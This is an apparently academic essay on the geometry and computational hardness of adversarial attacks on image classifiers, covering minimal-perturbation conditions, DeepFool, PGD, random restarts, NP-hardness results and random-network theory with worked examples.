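Some of these failures leave a trace in the final perturbation. Let s be the rival's score relative to the correct class, and let δ be the minimal perturbation in L2, so that x + δ lies on the boundary s = 0. Leave pixel limits aside and assume that s has a non-zero gradient there. If t is any direction in which the boundary runs at this point, then ∇s · t = 0, as for every contour. Moving the end point a small distance h along t changes the squared length of δ by about 2h(δ · t). As in the attack of Carlini and Wagner, a slanted arrival would leave room to shorten the perturbation, so δ · t must be zero. This leaves only the direction of the gradient:

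δ = λ ∇s(x + δ), with λ > 0

The factor λ must be positive. If λ were negative, moving back toward the original image would raise the score, so a slightly shorter perturbation would also succeed.

The formula uses the gradient at the end point, so the best perturbation is perpendicular to the contour where it ends but can be at any angle to the contour where it starts. At (0, 0.5) the gradient is (0, 4), which is parallel to the perturbation, while the gradient at the origin is perpendicular to both. For other norms, the perturbation must be a steepest step of its size according to the gradient at the end point.

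Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, used the condition to test DeepFool on a CIFAR-10 network. They scaled each perturbation so that it ended on the boundary and measured its angle to the gradient there. Many perturbations were clearly not parallel to it. DeepFool also tended to overshoot, and most perturbations still worked after losing nearly a tenth of their length. The remedy replaces a perturbation r by its projection onto the gradient g at its end point:

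r ← (r · g / ‖g‖²) g

The best version alternates this projection with DeepFool steps that bring the image back to the boundary. It reduced the median perturbation from 0.15 to 0.10, using 32 gradient computations instead of 14.

The projection does not help an attack that has reached (1, 0). The gradient there is (1, 0), parallel to the perturbation, even though the perturbation is twice as long as necessary. The derivation compared δ only with its immediate neighbours on the boundary, so every smooth local optimum satisfies the condition, and satisfying it is not evidence that the attack has found the global optimum. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, make this limitation explicit for a search along the boundary. The cosine between the perturbation and the gradient equals 1 exactly at the stationary points, where no small move gives a first-order gain. For smooth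 two-class problems, their theorem guarantees that the search approaches such a point, but it does not bound the point's distance from the original image.

The end point of a boundary search depends on its starting point. From the misclassified image (0.8, 0.9), a binary search towards the origin meets the boundary at about (0.44, 0.5), and following the boundary leads to (0, 0.5). The route from the original image through these points is about 2.2 units long, while the final perturbation has length 0.5. A search that starts at (1, 0.2) ends at (1, 0) instead.

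This also affects measurements of how well gradients point toward the nearest boundary point. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) compares the gradient at an image with the direction perpendicular to the boundary at the point DeepFool finds, which it assumes is the nearest. In the single-class reading of the two-score example, the two directions would agree perfectly, since both are (1, 0), even though the nearest boundary point lies at right angles to them.

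### What curvature adds

Some points that satisfy the condition are not even local optima. One example uses the smooth score s = a + b² − 1, with the original image again at the origin. Its boundary is the curve a = 1 − b². At (1, 0) the gradient and the perturbation are parallel, yet moving along the boundary in either direction shortens the perturbation. The nearest boundary points are (0.5, 0.71) and (0.5, −0.71), at a distance of 0.87 and in directions 55 degrees from the gradient at the origin.

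A second test exposes the false candidate. Let d be the length of the perturbation, and suppose that at a small sideways distance t the boundary lies κt²/2 closer to the original image than a straight boundary would. The squared distance from the original image to the boundary is then approximately

(d − κt²/2)² + t² ≈ d² + (1 − κd)t²

The point is a local optimum if κ is smaller than 1/d in every sideways direction, meaning that the boundary bends towards the image less sharply than a sphere of radius d centred on the image. The curve above has κ = 2 at (1, 0), where d = 1, so that point is not a local optimum. In the two-score example both boundaries are straight, so (1, 0) and (0, 0.5) are both local optima. Curvature can therefore be used to rule out points that are not local optima, but not to determine which local optimum is nearest to the image.

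Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues justify their linear approximation partly by earlier findings that boundaries have a small mean curvature around data. A candidate can still fail the test when the mean is small, because the boundary around an MNIST digit extends in 783 directions and strong curvature in just one of them is enough.

Attacks seldom stay stuck at points that fail the test. In the curved example with a budget of 0.9, an attack that starts exactly at the origin goes to (0.9, 0), where the score is −0.1. If it is nudged slightly sideways, the deviation grows with each step, and the attack moves along the edge of the budget to about (0.5, 0.75), where the score is 0.06. But in the two-score example, a small nudge at (0.7, 0) shrinks away and the attack still fails.

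### Five causes of a miss

A choice between rival classes is the easiest cause to address, because the attacker can run one search per class, but the extra runs require more computation. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, still describe this trade-off in Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Its untargeted variants are fast but less effective, while its targeted variants are very effective but computationally demanding.

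A flat stretch before a steep one is harder to handle, because the gradient at the original image is unaffected by the steep part. In the single-class reading, the gradient at least has a direction, although it leads to the farther boundary. If the score were −1 + ReLU(4b − 1), the gradient at the origin would be zero and the search would not move, even though the boundary would be only 0.5 away.

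When the gradient turns along the way, the likely size of the miss depends on the distance. Let K again be the most that the gradient can change per unit of distance. Between the original image and the nearest boundary point it then changes by at most Kd. The best perturbation is parallel to the gradient at the end, so its angle θ to the gradient at the start satisfies

sin θ ≤ Kd / ‖∇s(x)‖

as long as the right-hand side is below 1. With the earlier figures, a gradient of length 3.16 and K = 10, a boundary point 0.03 away limits the angle to about 5 degrees. If the boundary is straight, following the starting gradient then lengthens the perturbation by at most half a per cent. At a distance of 0.16 the limit is 30 degrees and the possible excess about 16 per cent. An attack that recomputes the gradient after each step can correct some of this.

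Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues cite a related result that the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at the nearest boundary point becomes arbitrarily small as the image approaches the boundary. This cannot hold at a corner where two boundaries meet. In the two-score example, the image (0.97, 0.49) has rival scores of −0.03 and −0.04, so the gradient leads to a boundary 0.03 away, while the other boundary is only 0.01 away. The first distance remains three times the second as the image moves in a straight line towards the corner (1, 0.5).

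Pixel limits can turn the smallest successful perturbation away from the gradient even when the score is linear. Suppose the score is 3a + b − 1.5, where a and b are the changes to two pixels, and the attack succeeds when the score reaches zero. Without limits, the smallest successful perturbation is (0.45, 0.15), which is parallel to the gradient. If the first pixel is so bright that it can rise by only 0.3, the smallest is (0.3, 0.6), which is 45 degrees off the gradient. The perturbation now has to be parallel to the gradient only across the pixels that have not reached a limit. Croce and Hein (2019) point out in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* that DeepFool jumps to the linear boundary and then clips the pixels to the valid range. In this example, clipping gives (0.3, 0.15), where the score is −0.45, and each further jump removes only a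 tenth of the remaining gap. Croce and Hein instead compute the nearest valid point on the linear boundary exactly, in about the time it takes to sort the pixels, and so reach (0.3, 0.6) in one step. The limits create no false optimum here, because the set of valid successful images is convex, but a search with few steps may stop short of the boundary.

The remaining cause is a loss that is a poor stand-in for distance. The margin considers only the leading rival, while cross-entropy gives every rival a weight equal to its probability. If the two scores in the example belong to different classes, the gradient of cross-entropy at the origin is

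0.24 × (1, 0) + 0.09 × (0, 4) = (0.24, 0.36)

It leans towards the nearer boundary, and a search in small steps crosses that boundary near (0.16, 0.5), at a distance of 0.52. But this success depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying all the scores by ten changes no label or distance, yet the gradient then points in the direction (1, 0.0002) and the attack ends at (0.7, 0) again. Croce and Hein note that larger scores also make this gradient shrink towards zero for correctly classified images. In computer arithmetic it can round to exactly zero, which leaves the attack without a direction.

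Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, give a similar three-class example in which the margin fails and cross-entropy succeeds. With their printed weights, the nearest boundary is 0.50 away, so the example needs a somewhat larger budget than the stated 0.4. Cross-entropy also did better on some of the 25 trained networks they tested, although the margin was more reliable on average. Neither loss helps when both scores are pieces of a single rival class. Cross-entropy then rises and falls with that class's score, so its gradient at the origin points along (1, 0), like the margin's.

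## Why can an attacker rarely know the whole landscape?

In the two-score example, an attacker could find the better perturbation by checking every point on a grid. With a spacing of 0.1, only about 150 points fall in a disc of radius 0.7. This search is infeasible for a real image because each additional pixel value multiplies the number of grid points.

An attacker cannot test every point on even the coarsest grid, which has two values per dimension, such as the lowest and highest that an L-infinity budget allows. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so its grid has 2³⁰⁷² points, or about 10⁹²⁵. For an MNIST digit, the number is about 10²³⁶. A computer testing 10¹⁸ images every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁶ points. A trillion tests would cover every combination of only about 40 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

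An attacker can use each result to decide where to look next instead of working through a grid. How much this helps depends on how much the attacker can infer about the rest of the landscape from one result.

### A flat function with one hidden dip

If the output could jump freely between neighbouring images, a test at one image would reveal nothing about any other. Theorists therefore assume a speed limit. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its value changes by at most L per unit of distance. Nesterov (2012), in *Lecture 1*, a lecture on the complexity of optimisation, gives a lower bound for such functions on the unit cube under the L-infinity norm. In the worst case, any method that uses only function values needs at least

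(L / 2ε)ⁿ

tests to find a point whose value is within ε of the minimum, where n is the number of dimensions.

The proof uses an imaginary opponent who answers the searcher's tests. For example, if there are two pixels, L is 4 and the searcher wants an error below 1, the bound is 2² = 4 tests. The unit square can be divided into four smaller squares with sides of 0.5. The opponent answers 0 to every test, and after three tests at least one small square contains no test point. The opponent can then choose a function that is 0 outside that square and falls inside it with slope 4 towards the centre. The centre is 0.25 from the edges, so the minimum is −1. The three answers fit both this function and one that is 0 everywhere, so the searcher cannot rule out an error of 1.

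With 3,072 pixels, the same construction has 2³⁰⁷² small cubes, and the searcher must test a point in every one. Nesterov calls the opponent a resisting oracle because it makes up the bad function only after the search has stopped. He also notes that a uniform grid is optimal in the worst case, so choosing the test points more cleverly does not help against this opponent.

The same argument applies to an attack with a budget. Suppose the margin is 1 at every image the attacker has tested, it can change by at most 40 per unit of L-infinity distance, and the budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. Each test then rules out misclassified images within 1/40, or 0.025, of the tested image. Any two corners of the allowed box differ by twice the budget, about 0.063, in at least one pixel value, so a single test can rule out at most one of the 2³⁰⁷² corners. If the margin could change by at most 30 per unit,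 one test at the original image would rule out the whole box, since 1/30 is more than the budget. The number of tests needed to rule out the whole box therefore jumps directly from one to about 10⁹²⁵.

Access to gradients does not solve this problem. *Information-Based Complexity of Convex Programming* (Nemirovski, 1994) calls information local if the result of a test depends only on the function in the immediate neighbourhood of the test point. Gradients and all higher derivatives are local in this sense, and on the flat part of the opponent's function they are all zero, wherever the dip is. *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2017) cites a result by Nemirovski and Yudin for smoother functions, whose first p derivatives are all Lipschitz. Even if each test returns every derivative, the number of tests needed grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^(n/p).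 Greater smoothness reduces the exponent, but the exponent still grows with the dimension n.

Random search does no better. If the opponent hides the dip in a random cube, a search with a trillion tests has a probability of at most about 10⁻⁹¹³ of finding it.

Practical algorithms for global optimisation run into the same limit. The Piyavskii–Shubert algorithm uses the Lipschitz constant to work out how good each untested region could be, then tests the most promising one. According to *Regret analysis of the Piyavskii-Shubert algorithm for global Lipschitz optimization* (2020), no algorithm has a better worst-case guarantee, yet its error after N tests in n dimensions can be of order N^(−1/n). Halving the error then takes 2ⁿ times as many tests. The LIPO algorithms draw random candidates and skip those that the Lipschitz constant already rules out. *LIPO+* (Serré, Beja-Battais and colleagues,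 2024) proves that this family quickly approaches pure random search as the dimension grows. This happens because each test rules out a share of the volume that shrinks towards zero. A cube half as wide as the search region fills a quarter of it in two dimensions but only one part in 10⁹²⁵ in 3,072 dimensions, so the algorithm can skip almost no candidates.

### Why a trained network need not be the worst case

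Nesterov (2018), in *Nonlinear Optimization*, himself calls the bound "very pessimistic". It applies to the hardest function in a very large class, and the proof adapts that function to the search. A trained network is fixed before the attack begins, so its weak spots don't depend on where the attacker looks.

Many functions also give a search more information than the flat one does. *Regret analysis of the Piyavskii-Shubert algorithm for global Lipschitz optimization* replaces the full dimension with a function's near-optimality dimension, which measures how many small regions could still contain the optimum as the tolerance tightens. This dimension is zero if the function falls steadily towards a single minimum from every side. But moderate structure is not enough. One earlier analysis corresponds to a near-optimality dimension of half the full dimension, or 1,536 for a CIFAR-10 picture,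 and halving the error would then still take about 10⁴⁶² times as many tests.

The architecture of a network does not exclude the worst case either. Two rectified units produce an absolute value, because |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t). The margin

1 − ReLU(2 − k Σ |xᵢ − cᵢ|)

is therefore a small network with 6,145 such units for a CIFAR-10 picture. Its value is 1 almost everywhere and −1 at the picture c, and a large k makes the dip as narrow as anyone likes. If real classifiers are kinder than this, the credit belongs to training and to the data.

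This small network also shows a gap in the query bound, which counts tests but not what an attacker can work out algebraically from the weights. An attacker who sees only outputs has practically no chance of finding c, but a white-box attacker, who sees the weights, can read c directly from them.

### Does knowing every weight solve the problem?

Sometimes algebra really does reveal the whole landscape. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, both in 500 dimensions. One network squared the outputs of its hidden units, so its decision boundary was an ellipsoid. After a suitable rotation of the input, the boundary has the equation

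Σ αᵢ zᵢ² = 1

and the network is perfect exactly when all 500 coefficients αᵢ lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, the network made no mistake on 20 million random test points. Yet 325 of its coefficients were outside the range, so misclassified points certainly existed. Nobody had to search for them.

For networks of rectified units, no such shortcut works in general. Each unit is either on or off, and once the pattern of on and off units is fixed, the network is linear and the problem is easy. But if k units could switch within the budget, there are up to 2ᵏ patterns to consider, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

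Part of the difficulty is in the problem itself, whatever method the attacker chooses. In their 2017 paper on the verification program Reluplex, Katz, Barrett and colleagues considered a network of rectified units and a list of linear conditions on its inputs and outputs. They proved that deciding whether any input meets all the conditions is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than a power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and a fast method for one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

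Asking whether an adversarial input exists within a given L-infinity distance is a problem of this form. The budget supplies two linear conditions per pixel, and the requirement that a rival class score at least as high as the correct one supplies another. A hard general problem can have easy special cases, but this is not one of them, as a small construction shows. Nesterov's lecture opens with the problem of stones. Given n stones with whole-number weights a₁, …, aₙ, can someone divide them into two piles of equal weight? The problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as everything in NP. Now let xᵢ be the change to pixel i divided by the budget, so that it lies between −1 and 1, and let a rival class have the score

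Σ |xᵢ| − |Σ aᵢxᵢ| − n

relative to the correct class. The first sum reaches n only if every xᵢ is 1 or −1, which assigns each stone to a pile. The second term is zero only if the piles balance. The score therefore reaches zero, and the attack succeeds, exactly when an equal division exists. With stones of weight 3, 2 and 1, the perturbation (1, −1, −1) succeeds. With weights 3, 1 and 1, no perturbation brings the score above −1/3. Anyone who could always decide quickly whether the attack can succeed could also solve the problem of stones.

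Nesterov adds that the problem is easy when the weights are small, so this construction is hard only for networks with very large weights. The proof by Katz and colleagues does not have this limitation. It starts from 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of short logical conditions.

Finding a nearly minimal perturbation can also be hard. Weng, Zhang and colleagues proved in 2018 that, unless every problem in NP has a fast solution, no fast algorithm can guarantee to approximate the minimal L1 perturbation to within a factor of 0.99 ln n for every network of rectified units, where n is now the number of neurons. With 10,000 neurons, that factor is about 9. A fast algorithm therefore cannot guarantee to come within ten per cent of the minimum, or even within a factor of two, for networks in general.

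The theorems rule out a fast method that works on every network, but they don't prove that any particular trained network is hard to attack optimally. A fast method could still work on most networks people actually train, and a slow one could still find the exact minimum for a small network. Gilmer and colleagues note that finding the nearest error is NP-hard in general, so they use a standard gradient attack to estimate the distance to it.

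### One gradient against many random probes

The gradient is attractive because it takes little computation. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so a white-box attacker can get all 3,072 slopes of a CIFAR-10 picture, one for each input value, with about as much computation as three forward passes. These slopes describe the landscape only at a single point.

Gradients speed up local search by a large but limited factor. *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* (Nesterov, 2011) studies methods that move in random directions and use only function values. On convex functions, where every local minimum is global, these methods usually need at most n times as many iterations as gradient methods, where n is the number of variables. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 variables, so by this estimate a local search without gradients would be at most a few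 thousand times slower. An attacker can often manage that, but nobody has the computing power for a global search in the worst case.

Carmon and colleagues show, by contrast, that gradient descent on a smooth function reaches a point where the gradient is no longer than ε within 2KΔ/ε² steps. K is again the limit on how fast the gradient changes, and Δ is the height of the starting point above the lowest value. If K is 10, Δ is 1 and ε is 0.1, then 2,000 steps are enough, whether the function has two variables or two million. The guarantee does not strictly cover networks of rectified units, whose gradient jumps at the creases. A search can thus find a nearly level point quickly, but finding out whether a lower point exists becomes exponentially harder as the number of variables grows.

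A random direction's cosine with the gradient is typically 1/28 for an MNIST digit, and it shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. If the direction is drawn as an arrow of length 1, the cosine is the arrow's component along the gradient. The squares of the arrow's d components add up to 1, so for a random direction each square is 1/d on average. The typical cosine is therefore about 1/√d, or 1/55 for a CIFAR-10 picture. For a picture of that size, even the best of a million random directions achieves only about 9 per cent of the gradient's gain. The chance that a single random direction lies within 60 degrees of the gradient, close enough to keep half the gain, is below 10⁻¹⁹².

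Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, turn this geometry into a theorem about noise. Suppose that the decision boundary is flat and lies at distance ε from an image, and that someone adds a random perturbation drawn uniformly from the L2 ball of radius δ, where δ is at least ε. The chance that the perturbed image lands on the other side is at most

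½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

They also tested trained networks. For pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, a gradient attack succeeded on about 90 per cent of test images. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of these images, from balls up to ten times as large as the smallest successful perturbation they had found.

| Radius of the ball, as a multiple of the attack's perturbation | Flat-boundary limit on the chance per sample | Test images that at least one of 2,000 samples fooled |
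|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁻¹⁹² | 0.17% |
| 5 | 10⁻²⁷ | 2.57% |
| 10 | 10⁻⁷ | 40.57% |

The experiment confirms that noise is a poor substitute for an attack, since noise from a ball of twice the radius almost never fooled the classifier. But noise succeeded far more often than it would have if the boundary were flat at the measured distance. With a flat boundary, 2,000 samples at ten times the radius should have fooled the classifier on about one image in 5,000, but they fooled it on two in five.

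There are two likely explanations. The attack may have missed the nearest boundary, since the perturbation it finds is only an upper bound on the minimum. A flat boundary would have to be at only 0.3 of the distance the attack found to give one success in 2,000 samples at five times the radius. Alternatively, the boundary may bend towards the image in many directions, or consist of several pieces, so that noise has more chances to cross it. The experiment cannot distinguish these cases, but in both, the theorem's single flat boundary is too simple a picture of these networks.

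Sutton and colleagues also note that the contrast they find between noise and attack requires some margin between images and the boundary. If the typical distance to the boundary shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows, random noise keeps a fixed chance of crossing it.

### Restarts in 3,072 dimensions

The same formula shows what happens to random restarts. In the two-score example, the rival scores were a − 1 and 4b − 2, and a search within an L2 budget of 0.7 succeeded only if it started where 4b − 2 was the larger. Now let a and b be the changes along two perpendicular directions in a space of d dimensions, and let all other directions leave the scores alone. The better basin is the part of the ball where

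4b − a > 1

The edge of this region is flat and lies 1/√17, or about 0.243, from the original image, which is 0.346 of the ball's radius. A flat cut there takes a piece called a spherical cap off the ball. The cap's share of the ball is at most ½(1 − 0.346²)^(d/2), or ½ × 0.88^(d/2), where d is the number of dimensions. For 3,072 dimensions, that share is less than about 10⁻⁸⁵·⁶.

| Dimensions | Chance that a random start lies in the better basin |
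|---|---|
| 2 | 28% |
| 10 | 12% |
| 100 | about 1 in 6,000 |
| 784 (MNIST) | about 10⁻²³ |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | about 10⁻⁸⁷ |

A billion restarts on the CIFAR-10 version raise the chance of success to only about 10⁻⁷⁸. Almost every start is about 0.7 from the original image, because nearly all the volume of a ball in 3,072 dimensions lies just beneath its surface. But that distance is spread over thousands of directions, so a and b are typically only about 0.013 in size, far too small for 4b − a to exceed 1.

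The calculation assumes that there is only one better basin. If there were many in different directions, their shares of the random starts would add up. The calculation also assumes that the basin's edge stays at a fixed distance from the original image. If the second score were 4b − 1.05 instead of 4b − 2, the two scores would nearly tie at the original image, the edge would be only 0.012 away, and about one start in six would be in the better basin even in 3,072 dimensions. Random restarts can therefore help when two options score almost the same at the original image, but not when the better basin begins well away from it.

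The chance of starting in the better basin also depends on the shape of the budget. Under an L-infinity budget of 0.7, each pixel value gets its own random starting change of up to 0.7. If a and b are two individual pixel values, about 32 per cent of starts lie in the better basin, however many other pixels the image has. The chance becomes very small again if each of the two directions involves all the pixels, because random changes to thousands of pixels largely cancel along such a direction.

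### What a two-dimensional plot leaves out

Researchers often draw a loss surface by choosing two directions through an image and plotting the loss over the plane that they span. This plot shows only a tiny part of the landscape, because the full space has 3,072 dimensions. Even the direction in a random plane that is closest to a given perturbation typically has an overlap of only √(2/3,072), or about 1/39, with it. A flat decision boundary 0.5 from the image would therefore typically cross the plane no closer than about 20 from the image, so a plot that extends one unit in each direction would not show it.

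Gilmer and colleagues demonstrated the effect on their two spheres, this time with a ReLU network. It also made no errors on 20 million random points, and a plot over two random directions showed an almost perfect boundary between the spheres. But a form of PGD that stays on the sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere, although the closest pair among 10,000 random points on it was 1.25 apart. The boundary looked badly warped when one of the two plotted directions led to an error found by the attack, and when both did, the network misclassified the entire visible slice of the outer sphere.

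Using an attack to choose a plot's directions therefore makes the plot far more informative, but only about what the attack has already found. In the two-score example, a plot of the loss over the gradient direction and one random direction would look perfectly smooth and would miss the better boundary. Plotting every pair of individual pixel values in a CIFAR-10 picture would take 4.7 million plots, and would still miss any weakness that requires three pixels to change together.

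### Training is high-dimensional too

Training a neural network is also a search in a space of millions of dimensions, and gradient methods handle it well, which might suggest that high dimension is not such an obstacle. Carmon and colleagues cite the strong empirical success of local search in training neural networks. They also mention several statistical problems, such as some forms of matrix completion, in which every point where a local search can settle is provably close to a global minimum.

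But training has far more freedom than an attack. ResNet-18, a common network for CIFAR-10, has about 11 million weights, more than 3,500 times the 3,072 values in an image, and only 50,000 training images to fit. A very large number of weight settings therefore fit the data, and a search that can't make progress in some directions can usually make progress in others. An attacker can change only the image's 3,072 values, because the weights are fixed.

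Attacking an image differs from training a network more in how far the solution may be from the starting point than in the number of variables. An attack has to satisfy only one condition, a margin below zero, and with 3,072 variables it is easy to find some misclassified image. But the attacker has to stay within the budget, and a minimum-norm attack has to find the closest solution, so a good solution farther away is no use. A trainer can accept any weights that give a low loss, however far they have moved from their starting values.

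Trainers can also change the landscape when training goes badly. They can widen the network, alter its layers or pick another starting point, and they keep the designs on which gradient descent works. The attacker cannot change the network, which may come from a defender with a strong incentive to make its gradients misleading.

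## Why do gradient attacks succeed so often all the same?

Gradient attacks rarely fail against ordinary networks, even though a random start almost never lands in an isolated basin in 3,072 dimensions. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) attacked a CIFAR-10 network with 20 steps of PGD within an L-infinity budget of 4/255, and the network classified only 0.2 per cent of the test pictures correctly. Such attacks succeed partly because high dimension, which makes a global search hopeless, also tends to bring the decision boundary close to the picture.

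### A boundary close to every picture

Suppose a classifier decides between two classes by the sign of w · x, where the weight vector w points in a random direction. The L2 distance from the picture x to the boundary is again the score divided by the gradient's length:

|w · x| / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖ |cos θ|

Here θ is the angle between the picture and the weight vector. In d dimensions its cosine is again typically about 1/√d, so the distance to the boundary is about ‖x‖/√d. If the root mean square of the pixel values is 0.5, the picture has length 0.5√d, and the distance is about 0.5 regardless of d.

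| Dimensions | Length of the picture | Distance to the boundary, as a share of that length | Typical change per value, in steps of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 14 | 3.6% | 4.6 |
| 3,072 | 28 | 1.8% | 2.3 |
| 150,528 | 194 | 0.26% | 0.3 |

The image, like a random direction, is barely aligned with the gradient, so its score is small compared with the change that a short step along or against the gradient can make.

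A trained weight vector is not random, and training could align it with the pictures. If the cosine between the weight vector and the CIFAR-10 picture were 0.3, the boundary would be 8.3 away from the picture instead of 0.5. The calculation therefore applies to the case without such alignment.

The argument extends to a curved score if the gradient stays nearly the same all the way to the boundary. Suppose the gradient never changes by more than a fraction q of its starting length. A perturbation of length r can then change the score by at most (1 + q)r times that starting length, while a step of length r along the gradient changes it by at least (1 − q)r times that length. The gradient step that reaches the boundary is therefore at most (1 + q)/(1 − q) times as long as the minimal perturbation. It is at most 22 per cent longer if q is 0.1, and up to three times as long if q is 0.5. For a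 given q, this limit does not depend on the number of dimensions. In the two-score example, the gradient changes from (1, 0) to (0, 4), so q is about 4 and the argument gives no guarantee.

### Random networks at three scales

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, prove that a large class of untrained networks is nearly linear in this sense. Their network has k hidden units:

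f(x) = (1/√k) Σ aᵢ ψ(wᵢ · x)

The weight vectors wᵢ are random with length about 1, each aᵢ is randomly +1 or −1, ψ is a fixed function such as ReLU, and the input has length √d. With high probability, the output is at most a constant in size, the gradient's length is at least a constant, and, if ψ is smooth, the gradient changes by only about 1/√d per unit of distance, up to logarithmic factors. A single gradient step of roughly constant length, which is much shorter than the input when d is large, is therefore enough to flip the sign of the output.

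There may be more hidden units than dimensions, but the number of units must grow more slowly than exponentially with the number of dimensions. Daniely and Shacham had proved a similar result in 2020, but their proof required far fewer units than dimensions and many gradient steps.

How close such a network is to linear depends on the distance from the image. A network of rectified units is exactly linear until a unit switches on or off. At somewhat larger distances, still much smaller than √d, a few units switch but the gradient hardly changes. Adversarial perturbations are of this intermediate size, which Bubeck and colleagues call mesoscopic. At distances comparable with √d, the landscape may be very complicated.

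Switching does little harm because it changes the gradient only slightly. In 3,072 dimensions, a fixed perturbation of length 1 at right angles to the input switches a given rectified unit with a probability of about 0.6 per cent. In a network with 10,000 hidden units, about 57 switch, while roughly 5,000 are on. The units' contributions to the gradient have random signs and largely cancel, so the gradient changes by about 11 per cent of its length.

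Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extend the result to networks with any fixed number of layers. The perturbation is again about ‖x‖/√d, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with depth. The narrowest layer must be wider than a power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width, and in the proof that power is 240 times the number of hidden layers. If the proof's unspecified constant is set to 1, a network with one hidden layer and a largest width of 1,000 would need about 10²⁰¹ units in its narrowest layer. The theorem therefore describes a trend as networks grow and does not cover any network in use. Later work removed the width restrictions for fully connected networks.

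Bartlett and colleagues also show that some limit on depth is necessary. If the number of layers grows as a suitable power of the input dimension, a random network can compute a nearly constant function, which has no adversarial examples but is useless as a classifier.

Most image classifiers are convolutional, which means they apply the same weights at every position in the picture. For random networks of this kind, *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that a perturbation no longer than ‖x‖/√d can change the sign of the output. Here d counts only the values at a single position, and a colour picture has three, so the bound is about 58 per cent of ‖x‖. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) notes that this bound is not optimal and that the proof does not show how to find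 the perturbation.

### Trained networks are less linear

Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether training preserves near-linearity. The experiment on the CIFAR-10 network suggests that training preserves it only in part. A single gradient-sign step that used the whole budget of 4/255 left 38.0 per cent of the pictures correctly classified, while seven PGD steps left 0.5 per cent. If the scores had been linear across the budget, the single step should have done about as well. The gradient at the original picture therefore often predicted the scores poorly across the whole budget, but the attack succeeded once it recomputed the gradient a few times.

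Melamed and colleagues prove that a trained two-layer network is nearly linear, but only in directions perpendicular to the flat subspace that contains its training data. Earlier work had shown that adversarial perturbations exist in these directions. The proof's conditions are restrictive, since the data must lie in such a subspace and training may change only the first layer. Each update then adds a combination of training pictures to that layer's weight vectors, so the parts of those vectors perpendicular to the subspace keep their random starting values.

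The same paper measures how much the gradient changes within the budget for robust networks on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The change was very small in random directions and larger along the gradient. The average change was nearly the same on both datasets, although ImageNet pictures have 49 times as many dimensions, and the paper presents this as evidence for near-linearity. This evidence fits the theory only loosely. The theory covers perturbations whose L2 length becomes negligible compared with √d as the dimension d grows, but a fixed L-infinity budget allows lengths proportional to √d. The networks had also been trained against attacks, which itself makes the loss more linear. The paper also suggests that scores may be less linear around pictures that are hard to attack, where a gradient search is most likely to miss something.

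### What a hundred thousand restarts can show

Mądry and colleagues tested how much an attack's starting point matters. They took five pictures from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, started PGD from 100,000 random points within the L-infinity budget around each, and ran it until the loss levelled off. They did this for ordinary networks and for networks trained against PGD. For each picture and network, the final losses were closely bunched, with no extreme outliers.

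The end points were about as far apart as random points in the budget, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. If the loss had been linear across the budget, every run would have ended at the same corner. Along the straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point.

Two perturbations can be at nearly 90 degrees to each other and still agree on the changes that matter most. Suppose two perturbations of a CIFAR-10 image change every value by the full budget, agree on the 150 most important values and have random signs everywhere else. The cosine between them is about 0.05, which corresponds to an angle of about 87 degrees. Different runs may therefore have found the same useful changes and differed in the useless ones.

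Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find much better maxima than PGD. They acknowledged that isolated maxima with a much higher loss might exist, and their experiment could not have found very small basins. If a better basin attracted one start in 33,000, 100,000 starts would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding it. But in the 3,072-dimensional version of the two-score example, the better basin attracts about one start in 10⁸⁷. All 100,000 runs would end with the same loss even though a better perturbation exists, so the bunched losses do not rule out a better maximum.

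Later attacks did find more errors. For a network first trained on another dataset and then adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that 100 steps without restarts reduced robust accuracy only from 57.4 to 57.2 per cent. An outside evaluation with 1,000 restarts gave 52.9 per cent on a subset of 1,000 pictures. The choice of subset could easily account for a point or two of the 4.3-point difference, but probably not for all of it. A restart can expose an error without reaching a much higher loss, because two images with nearly equal losses may lie on opposite sides of the decision boundary.

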